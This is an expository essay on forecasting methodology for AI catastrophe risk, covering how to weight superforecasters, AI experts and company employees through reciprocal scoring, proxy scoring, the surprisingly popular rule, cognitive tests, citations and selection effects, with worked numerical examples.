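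Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives a reason to doubt the specialists who have been right so far. They built their reputations when the main uncertainty was technical, and they could often beat other forecasters by extending trends that seemed outlandish. Politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and these specialists have a weaker record on those subjects. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and then develop into agents, and its estimate of the size of 2024's largest training run was about right. Most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed.

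One forecaster's scenario is weak evidence about specialists in general. But if the pattern holds, giving each person a single weight across all subjects is too crude. An analyst could rely mainly on people with a record on AI for the chance of rapid progress, and give superforecasters more weight on how governments would respond. Each group would then count most where its record is best, though neither has a record on whether developers can control AI systems more capable than themselves.

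## Judging forecasters by how well they predict one another

Nobody will know before 2100 who was right about extinction by 2100, but an analyst can already score panelists on how well they predict one another's answers, a skill called intersubjective accuracy. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using such scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, both for distant events and for other hard-to-check judgments, such as which safety measures would help most. If people who predict their colleagues well also predict events well, an analyst could rank the members of an AI risk panel the day it finishes.

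### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that the XPT later used. An organizer recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two separate teams. Each person's pay depends on how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. As *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, the truth should then become a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

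Forecasters could also settle on a Schelling point other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. Answering 0 takes no effort, a quick search leads to 100 million, and careful modelling leads to 500 million. If all three choose the same one of these numbers, none of them can gain by switching. But suppose Anna always does the careful modelling, Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, and anyone who does it arrives at 500 million. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing it too.

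In a more general model, a forecaster who states f receives

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − cost of effort

where θ is the truth and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. The number α measures how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The best answer is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what they expect others to say. Karger and colleagues assume that each person has one independent, unbiased piece of evidence and nothing else to go on. That evidence is then the best guess about both the truth and the other forecasts, so honesty pays, and a larger prize makes people work harder.

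This result depends on forecasters having no information in common. Suppose everyone has seen a published estimate of 100, and one forecaster's own research points to 200. If the two deserve equal trust, the forecaster's honest estimate is 150. The forecaster also expects other people's research to point to 150 on average, so honest colleagues would report about 125, halfway between 100 and 150. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore report 125 too. But the colleagues can reason the same way, and each further round of this reasoning halves the distance to 100, until everyone repeats the published figure and the panel learns nothing from anyone's research. If everyone cares about the truth as much as the prize, the forecaster reports 133.

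Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which Waggoner and Chen similarly conclude that games of this kind bring out what the players know in common. The list of earlier AI risk estimates in the XPT's background material was shared knowledge of this sort and gave forecasters a common starting point.

A forecaster who thinks the others are biased can also score better by matching their bias than by answering honestly. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are unlikely to be badly biased. That reply is weak for AI, where superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress. A participant who anticipated this error in 2022 would have scored better by predicting slow progress.

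Private information raises a similar problem, since it doesn't help forecasters predict the answers of people who lack it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams, so that someone on the other team probably finds the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But large teams do not help with confidential knowledge inside an AI company, which nobody on the other team can look up. Forecasters might also be lazy, or agree on answers with a friend on the other team. Organizers can make both harder by keeping the teams anonymous and requiring everyone to contribute to the discussion.

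The XPT avoided some of these problems by asking each participant for two answers. Hadshar describes these as the participant's own forecast and a prediction of what the experts and superforecasters would say. Because the two were separate, participants did not have to misstate their own views to match other people's. But the reciprocal score depended only on the predictions about other people, so it did not directly reward participants for getting their own forecasts right.

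### What the experiments found

To test the method on questions whose answers could be checked, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 bonuses for accuracy, a second competed for the same bonuses for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third could win a bonus by lottery. The table gives the median participant's error relative to the lottery group's mean, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

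| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid to match superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central forecasts, paying people to match superforecasters worked as well as paying them for accuracy (p = 0.40). On the full set of percentiles, it produced about two thirds as much improvement, a significant difference (p = 0.03).

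One group was paid to match the superforecasters and another was paid for accuracy. The first group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median on only three of the ten questions. People in that group seem to have simply forecast the outcome as well as they could, which is how the method is meant to work.

However, the organizers told the 17 superforecasters that they would be scored on what happened, so everyone else was predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to get the outcome right. On a question about 2100, both groups can only be scored on how well they predict each other, and the experiment did not test whether people remain as honest and careful in that case.

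A second study came closer to those conditions. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams had two weeks and did not communicate with each other. The two teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 people said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by 15% on average.

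Agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, because both could read the same epidemiological models. The teams also forecast how many people would die if no new policy were adopted, and those forecasts were far too low. The pooled median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and there were nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The policy rankings are harder to check. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did comparatively little. But they also thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though many real orders were less strict than the one in the question.

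### Scoring people against the crowd

In proxy scoring, which Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, the analyst pools everyone's forecasts and scores each person by their distance from the pooled forecast, which stands in for the unknown outcome. The method uses only ordinary forecasts and does not require any predictions about other people.

Scoring forecasters against their peers can reveal skill sooner than scoring them against outcomes, because an outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. The worse forecaster gets the better Brier score 30% of the time, when the event happens. If the crowd says 35%, a proxy score, which uses the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome, ranks the two correctly whatever happens. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of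 Crowds* gives this reduction in noise as a reason for measuring skill against peers. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to collect such records.

In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho scored forecasters on how similar their answers were to those of their peers, and found that this could identify talented forecasters before any event had resolved. They also note that past accuracy is the best known predictor of future accuracy, so peer scores are mainly useful for people without a track record. Hadshar reports that people with high reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones.

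Proxy scoring requires a crowd that is roughly right. In the example, if the crowd had said 45%, the proxy score would have favoured the worse forecaster every time. If the crowd's errors are unrelated to those of individual forecasters, they add the same amount to everyone's expected score and do not affect the ranking. But a forecaster who shares the crowd's errors looks better than they are. A forecaster who always agrees with the crowd gets a perfect proxy score, whereas contribution weights give them no credit because they add nothing to the crowd's forecast.

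The XPT's question about the MATH benchmark shows how this method could go wrong on AI questions. Superforecasters gave the actual result a probability of 9.3%. If forecasters had been scored by their squared distance from that figure, someone who said 50% would have received a penalty about 90 times as large as someone who said 5%. But the 50% forecast was much more accurate, with a squared error of 0.25 against the actual result, compared with 0.90 for the 5% forecast.

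### The surprisingly popular answer

Predictions about other people's answers can also correct a crowd that is wrong. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people expect. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, explains it with two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people answer yes to both, but they are right only about Columbia, since Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg.

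In McCoy's model of the Philadelphia question, everyone starts with a 58% belief that Philadelphia is the capital. If it is, 95% of people come across evidence that leads them to vote yes. If it is not, 67% still do, since Philadelphia is large and famous. By Bayes' rule, yes voters are then 67% confident in their answer and no voters are 83% confident in theirs. A yes voter therefore expects 86% of people to vote yes (0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%), and the same calculation gives 71% for a no voter. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% vote yes, so the surprisingly popular answer is no.

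The votes and confidence are the same for Columbia if people start out thinking there is a 33% chance that it is the capital, and 67% of them would vote yes if it were but only 17% if it were not.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
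| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two columns have the same votes and confidence but different correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, even if everyone reasons perfectly. People's predictions about others provide the missing information.

McCoy tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. The rule did best in every study. The 2017 paper reported about 21% fewer errors than majority voting and, where people had stated their confidence, about 24% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. The art results are especially relevant to biased panels because most people were too reluctant to say that a work was worth more than $30,000, and majority voting made this bias worse. The surprisingly popular answer removed the bias, which no average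 of the votes could have done.

The rule chooses between answers and does not produce a probability, so a panel on AI risk would have to vote on a question such as whether the risk exceeds 1%. It also relies on a better-informed minority that knows it is a minority. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can easily guess why others say Philadelphia, but on AI risk both sides think they understand the other side's mistake.

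Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, uses the same comparison to reward honesty. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, and accurate predictions add to the person's score. In the Philadelphia example, a "no" scores 0.62 and a "yes" scores -0.19. If everyone has the same starting beliefs and the panel is large, honesty is the best strategy as long as the others are honest too. Karger and colleagues cite a test by Frank and colleagues in which the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest.

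McCoy's model also gives a reason to expect intersubjective accuracy to go with real accuracy. In both examples, the people with the right answer predicted the vote better. Their predictions were off by 5 percentage points for Philadelphia, compared with 19 for the others, and by 17 for Columbia, compared with 42. This is because anyone who gives more probability to the actual state of the world also gives more probability to the votes it produces. This reasoning holds only if everyone starts from the same beliefs and differs only in their evidence.

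### Why one more question can help so much

Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, provide more general support for asking people about each other. They start from a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden, which shows that if an analyst does not know how the experts' information overlaps, then even under natural assumptions, no way of pooling their forecasts has a better worst case than following a randomly chosen expert. Chen and colleagues cite a related result for yes-or-no recommendations from a large group, where following a random member is the only rule with the best worst case.

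Experts' reports are hard to combine when they may repeat the same information. Suppose a quantity is the sum of four independent numbers, each zero on average. Three experts all know the first number, and each also knows a different one of the others. Each estimates the quantity by adding the two numbers they know, and they report 5, 2 and 7. If the shared number is 0, the total is 14. If it is 4, the experts' private numbers are 1, −2 and 3, and the total is 6. The analyst cannot tell from the reports which total is right.

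The analyst can solve the problem by asking the first expert to predict the second expert's report. The first expert knows the shared number but not the second expert's private number, which is zero on average, so the prediction equals the shared number. If the first expert predicts 4, the analyst can subtract 4 from each report, add the remainders, and then add 4 back once, which gives exactly 6.

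Frongillo and colleagues prove that one well-chosen question per expert is enough for perfect pooling, even when every subset of the experts shares some information that the rest lack. With n experts and only d questions, the best guaranteed error is 1 − d/n (0.5 for ten experts and five questions), where 0 means perfect pooling and 1 means ignoring the experts.

Some of the questions can be very hard to answer, such as what one expert expects a second to expect a third to say. In the worst case, a panel of 100 would need chains of reasoning that each involve considerably more than ten people. The experts must also know how information is distributed among them, an assumption similar to the shared starting beliefs in McCoy's model. The theorem therefore shows how much such questions can improve pooling, but real panels will gain less.

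This scheme is also hard to use for questions about 2100 because it requires a payment based on the actual outcome. The analyst pays the second expert according to the outcome and the first according to the second expert's report. Every chain of payments has to end at the outcome for honesty to be the only equilibrium. In reciprocal scoring, each team's pay depends on the other's answers, so the chain never reaches the outcome, which is why Anna, Bob and Charlie could all settle on 0. If nobody can collect a payment that depends on the outcome, organizers have to rely on participants who care about the truth anyway.

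### Better predictors of others saw less risk

The XPT provides the most direct evidence on how weighting by intersubjective accuracy would change estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The table uses Hadshar's medians for AI to compare the top fifth on this measure with everyone in the same group.

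| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Everyone | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

Using only the top fifth of each group on this measure would cut the equally weighted mean of the extinction medians from 1.69% to 0.16%. No weighting of the tournament's experts against its superforecasters made as large a difference, so it matters a lot whether the measure reflects skill.

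The case for skill is that the pattern appeared within both groups, and that people who forecast short-range questions well also tend to predict other people well. Skill would also explain the 2025 finding by Karger and colleagues that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, because people with the wrong answer in McCoy's model make this kind of mistake.

But people who assume that others think as they do would produce a similar pattern. Most participants were superforecasters, and most superforecasters gave low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate could predict the majority fairly well without special insight, while a worried expert had to imagine a view very different from their own. And since the two sides in the XPT differed in their starting assumptions as well as their evidence, McCoy's model does not imply that either side should be better at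 predicting others.

The top fifth of predictors in each group were below both groups' medians for extinction, so closeness to the majority does not explain everything. If it did, their estimates should have been near the medians they were predicting. The scoring could account for this. If it used squared differences between probabilities, as in the earlier experiments, then predicting 0% when the superforecasters' median is 0.38% carries almost no penalty, while predicting 3% carries a penalty nearly 50 times as large. People who assumed that others shared their very low estimates would have scored well, and people who assumed that others shared their high ones would have scored badly. The sample is also tiny, with only five AI experts in the top fifth.

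Hadshar adds a reason to doubt that superforecasters have a general talent for predicting what other people think. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Familiarity could explain the superforecasters' lead, since many of them have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, while the experts came from several fields and had less chance to learn one another's views.

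The pattern held for every source of risk, but this also adds little evidence. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too, so these results are closer to one finding than to several.

The questions that have since resolved allow a better test. Suppose, using invented figures, that intersubjective accuracy correlates at −0.3 with estimates of AI risk and at 0.6 with forecasting skill. If skill is the only link between them, it must correlate at −0.5 with risk estimates. Even if luck accounts for half the variation in short-run scores, accuracy on the resolved questions should then correlate at about −0.35 with risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, and a sample of 117 people would very probably have revealed a true correlation of −0.35. Any fairly strong version of the skill explanation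 has the same difficulty.

Intersubjective accuracy might still measure a kind of judgment that matters for forecasts about 2100 but not for forecasts of hydrogen prices in 2024. The institute could test this by comparing people who gave similar risk estimates and checking whether those who better predicted others' forecasts were also more accurate on resolved questions about AI. It could also score each participant only on predicting the group they did not belong to. Until such a test supports this idea, closeness to a low-estimating majority explains the XPT result at least as well as skill does, so the result is a poor reason to cut a pooled estimate by a factor of ten.

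### Mistaking a share of the panel for a probability

Predictions about other people are also easy to misreport. LEAP asked its panelists about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute's first report said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, so the answers were predicted shares of a future vote rather than probabilities.

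Two panelists can expect the same share of the panel to predict rapid progress even if one thinks it is two and a half times as likely as the other does. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to predict it if it happens and 17% if it does not, so their overall expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. Another panelist gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects shares of 80% and 4%, which also comes to 23%.

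The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores this question by squared error, which rewards stating the average expected share. Absolute error would instead reward the first panelist for saying 17%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel later said they had misread the question. Some of the 23% probably reflects people's own probabilities, but nobody can tell how much.

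The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It asked about panelists' votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the votes. Asking panelists to predict one another's answers also makes it possible to score someone who would call progress rapid whatever happened.

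Asking for both answers would keep these advantages. Panelists could state their own probability of rapid progress, then predict the vote. The institute could report the probabilities now and score the predictions in 2030. It would also have both answers, which the surprisingly popular rule and the truth serum require.

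## Credentials, psychological tests and self-rated expertise as signs of skill

Before any question resolves, an analyst can find out, for example, how panelists score on a reasoning test, how often they revise a forecast, and whether they have a doctorate or many publications. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) gathered 89 correlations from 16 papers between forecasting accuracy and possible signs of skill. The median correlation was 0.20 for signs other than past accuracy.

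They also compared many of the signs on one dataset of 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half, then checked how well the person's behaviour on one half predicted their accuracy on the other. In the table, a positive figure means the sign is associated with better forecasts.

| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
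| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Revising forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Open-mindedness, self-described | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness, self-described | −0.13 |

An analyst might rank a large panel by one sign of skill and keep the top quarter. If that sign has a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, the people kept will on average be as accurate as someone at about the 83rd percentile of the panel. With a correlation of 0.27 that falls to the 63rd percentile, and with 0.10 to the 55th, which is hardly better than choosing people at random.

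People's descriptions of their own thinking were poor guides to their forecasting skill. Foxes, who say they draw on many ideas rather than one big one, did better in Tetlock's study of experts but had no significant advantage in the tournament, where the correlation between fox-like answers and accuracy was 0.08. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that once a questionnaire becomes well known, people learn which answers make them look good. They advise analysts to watch what forecasters do, for example by counting how often they revise their forecasts, rather than asking how open-minded they are.

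### Revisions, coherence and written reasons

Frequent revision was also the strongest sign of skill in the 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.49. But the correlation disappeared when they analysed only each person's first forecast on a question. Frequent revisers started out no better than comparable forecasters and improved by following the news.

In the same study, scores on a pattern-completion test correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but at only 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some differences in ability. Forecasters of AI catastrophe get no such practice, so reasoning tests may matter more for a panel that answers each question only once.

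Some signs would favour one side of the dispute over AI regardless of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people whose first forecasts were closer to 0% or 100% tended to be slightly more accurate (0.15). On human extinction, nearly everyone whose forecast is close to either end is a sceptic. Written explanations raise a similar problem. In two studies that they review, forecasters who mentioned comparable cases were more accurate (0.18 and 0.32), and those who wrote more about the future were less accurate (−0.09 and −0.21). Someone who thinks advanced AI has no close precedent will write less about comparable cases and more about the future, so grading explanations this way would penalise that person for their conclusion. Forecasters who weighed opposing considerations were also more accurate (0.20 and 0.28), and people on either side can do that.

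Coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another, is easier to apply fairly. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, and puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10% if AGI arrives by 2070 and 1% if it does not. Those answers imply an overall risk of 5.5%, so if the panelist also states an overall risk of 1%, at least one of the answers must be wrong. Scores on an 18-item coherence test correlated at 0.50 with accuracy on 11 questions about politics, economics and public health. Scores on a nine-item version correlated at 0.39.

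These figures are high for a test that an analyst can mark the same day. But a panelist's answers can be perfectly coherent whether they put the overall risk at 0.1% or 50%, so checking for coherence mostly catches carelessness. It can justify giving less weight to someone whose answers contradict one another, but it would not remove most of the disagreement between sceptics and worried specialists.

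### A one-hour test of forecasting ability

The Forecasting Research Institute has combined several of these measures into short tests. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people recruited on Facebook 15 forecasting questions and a set of tests that took about 103 minutes. Average test scores correlated at 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. For a 17-minute selection of the tests, the correlation was 0.61. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation for the full set was 0.67.

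One of the most informative tests measures denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as larger than 1 in 10 because 9 is larger than 1. The test takes two or three minutes, and its scores alone correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The link is plausible because a forecaster who misjudges simple proportions will also misjudge how often similar events have happened.

The institute's finished version takes an hour and includes some real forecasting questions. *The forecasting proficiency test* reports that this version explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87. The top 20% of those tested forecast about as well as superforecasters. Two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an analyst who used that cut-off would reject the other third.

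Part of this success comes from the forecasting questions, which take a month or more to resolve. A blog post also called *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a former Good Judgment Project participant, describes an earlier version that explained more than 60% of the variance with those questions. It explained about 40% with the reasoning tasks alone, which are the only part an analyst can score on the first day.

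These correlations would probably be lower on a panel of AI experts, whose abilities vary less than the public's. Mellers and colleagues' volunteers all had degrees, and they scored almost as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Their combined scores on several reasoning tests correlated at only 0.22 with accuracy. In theory, a test that correlates at 0.67 with accuracy in a broad sample would correlate at about 0.41 in a group whose scores are half as spread out, and at 0.22 in one whose scores are a quarter as spread out. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tests gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones. Such tests are better suited to screening applicants for a panel than to ranking distinguished researchers. They predict accuracy on near-term questions, and a high score is no evidence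 that someone understands AI.

### Citations, fame and self-rated expertise

The usual measure of a researcher's standing is the h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite two studies of forecasts about research in the life sciences. In one, the h-index had no correlation with accuracy, and in the other the correlation was 0.15. Education also correlated only weakly with accuracy in a later tournament, at 0.13 among volunteers and 0.03 among paid online workers.

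Giving more weight to famous experts may make the combined judgment worse. In Tetlock's study, the experts who most often advised policymakers, consulted for government or business, and gave interviews tended to be more overconfident (0.33). Asking experts to rate one another could also favor the famous, because people mostly have opinions about colleagues they have heard of.

If a sign has nothing to do with skill, the damage from using it depends on how unequal the weights are. Suppose five experts are equally skilled and make independent errors. The weighted pool is then as accurate as a plain average of

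(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

experts. If they rate their own expertise at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the analyst uses those ratings as weights, the pool is as good as an average of 4.1 people, so little is lost. Citation counts are far more unequal. With 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 30,000 citations, the most cited expert gets 87% of the weight, and the pool is only as good as an average of 1.3 people.

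Weighting by self-ratings can still distort the combined estimate if experts with one view of the risk tend to be more confident. In the earlier panel of five, whose estimates run from 0.1% to 30%, the equally weighted mean is 8.8%. If self-ratings rise from 1 for the lowest estimate to 5 for the highest, the weighted mean is 13.4%, and reversing the ratings lowers it to 4.2%.

Analysts use self-ratings anyway because they are easy to get. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, estimate how well an organization's defences stop cyberattacks by pooling specialists' answers, weighting each answer in proportion to the specialist's self-rated expertise. They acknowledge that this arithmetic is invalid. A rating scale only ranks people, so someone who chooses 4 is not necessarily twice as expert as someone who chooses 2. As a precaution, they calculate the mean and median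 with and without the weights, then use the figure that rates the defences lowest.

In the Good Judgment Project, people's average self-ratings of expertise on one half of the questions correlated at 0.97 with their self-ratings on the other half. Since the questions covered many countries and subjects, the ratings seem to reflect a stable habit of confidence more than knowledge of a particular topic. But the volunteers were mostly generalists. If a researcher trains language models for a living, their claim to know how it is done is better evidence of expertise than a volunteer's feeling of being well informed about Syria.

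The case for using credentials is strongest when deciding whom to invite. All of these correlations come from people who had already joined a study, many of whom had met some requirement for education or professional standing. The correlations suggest that once everyone on a panel understands the questions, an analyst gains little by giving more weight to professors with more citations. They do not show that someone who has never heard of machine learning would forecast AI as well as a professor.

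### What AI researchers can be expert in

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) distinguish two meanings of "expert": someone whose judgment gets extra weight because of qualifications and experience, and someone who makes unusually accurate forecasts. They review research on safety risks to examine when the first kind of expert is likely to be the second. A specialist may have private information, a good understanding of causes, or a general talent for forecasting. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms".

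Even then, the advantage can be small. In one experiment they cite, insurance underwriters judged mortality risks like those they assess at work, and were only marginally better than lay people at some of the judgments. They also cite a review of eight other studies comparing experts with the public, but those studies measured only whether the experts' estimates differed from the public's, not whether they were accurate.

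The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable when events follow regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback (recounted in Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026). AI researchers meet these conditions for only some subjects.

AI researchers get the best feedback on the behaviour of existing systems. Someone who trains a model or tests its safeguards can often see within days whether a prediction was right, and can repeat the experiment many times. Feedback on the pace of progress is slower and rarer, because a forecast for next year's benchmarks takes a year to check and many benchmarks rise together. This is consistent with the results on the XPT's AI questions, where specialists did better than superforecasters but both groups made large errors. Researchers have had no feedback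 on predictions of social catastrophe, and they have no special training in how governments, armies or markets would respond to dangerous AI.

The best argument for still giving AI experts extra weight on catastrophe is that understanding causes is most valuable when there are no past cases to learn from. An engineer can calculate that a new bridge will fall without having seen one like it collapse. Rae and Alexander accept this kind of expertise for novel situations, provided the causal models have some predictive power. The dispute is then whether theories of how very capable AI would behave are reliable enough to use the way an engineer uses equations. Experiments on today's systems test parts of those theories, but nobody has been able to test them on systems that outperform people at everything.

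Superforecasters have had no feedback on AI catastrophe either, so the lack of feedback is a reason to keep the weights on that question close to equal rather than to favor one group.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Rae and Alexander point out that experts who disagree cannot all be accurate. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had published at leading AI conferences but disagreed widely about extinction, so publishing at such a conference does not ensure a good estimate of the risk.

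The wording of the questions also affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by people, compares two of that survey's questions about timing. Researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which explains some of the 69-year difference, but probably not all of it. Even when the definition stayed the same, changes in framing moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

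The difference between these dates affects any risk estimate based on them. Suppose that advanced AI would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe if it arrived by 2100, and no risk otherwise. The estimate is then above 5% with a median date of 2047 and below 5% with a median date of 2116. The researchers are the same in both cases, so weighting them differently would not show an analyst which of the two questions to use.

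The forecasts also changed greatly from a survey one year earlier. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years closer. Researchers had good reason to revise after a year of rapid progress, but revisions this large suggest that the previous forecasts rested on little firm knowledge.

A person's subgroup predicts their view less reliably than one might expect. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often disagree strongly about timing and risk. LEAP's experts also often disagreed strongly with others in their own profession. How organizers recruit experts seems to matter more than subgroup, as the gap between the XPT's and LEAP's estimates of catastrophe suggests.

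### Worried specialists and interested employees

Worried people are more likely to go into AI safety, which can raise the field's estimates without anyone learning anything. If 800 of 1,000 machine learning students put the risk at 1% and the other 200 put it at 20%, their mean is 4.8%. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second then take jobs in AI safety, the new specialists are 16 people who say 1% and 40 who say 20%. Their mean is 14.6%, about three times the students' mean.

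If the analyst knew these rates, giving each of the 16 ten times the weight of each of the 40 would bring the mean back to 4.8%. But this correction assumes that the worried students had no better grounds for their view than the others. If they were worried because they had read more of the research, the analyst would discard what they had learned. Machine-learning researchers outside AI safety are not a neutral baseline either, because some people who fear the technology will have refused to work on it.

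A better test would follow people over time. If specialists' estimates rise after they enter the field, selection at entry cannot be the cause, though pressure from colleagues could be. Researchers would also need to keep surveying people who leave, since some may have left because they stopped worrying about AI. Without such data, a modest discount for selection is easier to defend than a large one.

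AI company employees see unreleased models and internal test results, and this private information could improve their forecasts. But their pay also depends on the technology. This could push their estimates of risk down, because low estimates help to ward off regulation, or up, because talk of dangerous power can make a product sound impressive.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as they cannot audit their own accounts. Their paper comes from Forum AI, which develops independent evaluations and so also has an interest. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, but they also say that the leading laboratories are best placed to track how much of their own research is done by AI. Both recommendations make sense if employees supply facts and other people turn them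 into probabilities.

The nearest direct evidence comes from medicine. In a study that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, physicians who worked on a clinical trial predicted its results slightly less accurately than independent observers did, though the difference was not significant. It is unknown whether inside knowledge would help more in AI, where companies keep more of their results secret.

An expert with a conflict of interest can still deserve some weight. Suppose an employee's errors have a variance of 1, an outsider's have a variance of 2, and the errors are independent. If neither is biased, the best weight for the employee is 0.67. If the employee has a bias of one unit, the best weight falls to 0.50, and with a bias of two units it is still 0.29.

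The calculation changes for a large panel, because averaging removes the employees' individual errors but not a bias they share. With 20 employees and 20 outsiders, if the employees share a bias of one unit and the outsiders have none, the employees' best combined weight falls to 0.09. If the outsiders share a bias of similar size from an unrelated source, the employees' weight rises back to about 0.51. An analyst who discounts employees because of their salaries therefore needs some reason to believe that the outsiders are less biased as a group. On AI risk, the outsiders include superforecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI and people who chose their careers because they were worried about the risk.

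## How AI risk models combine human and simulated experts

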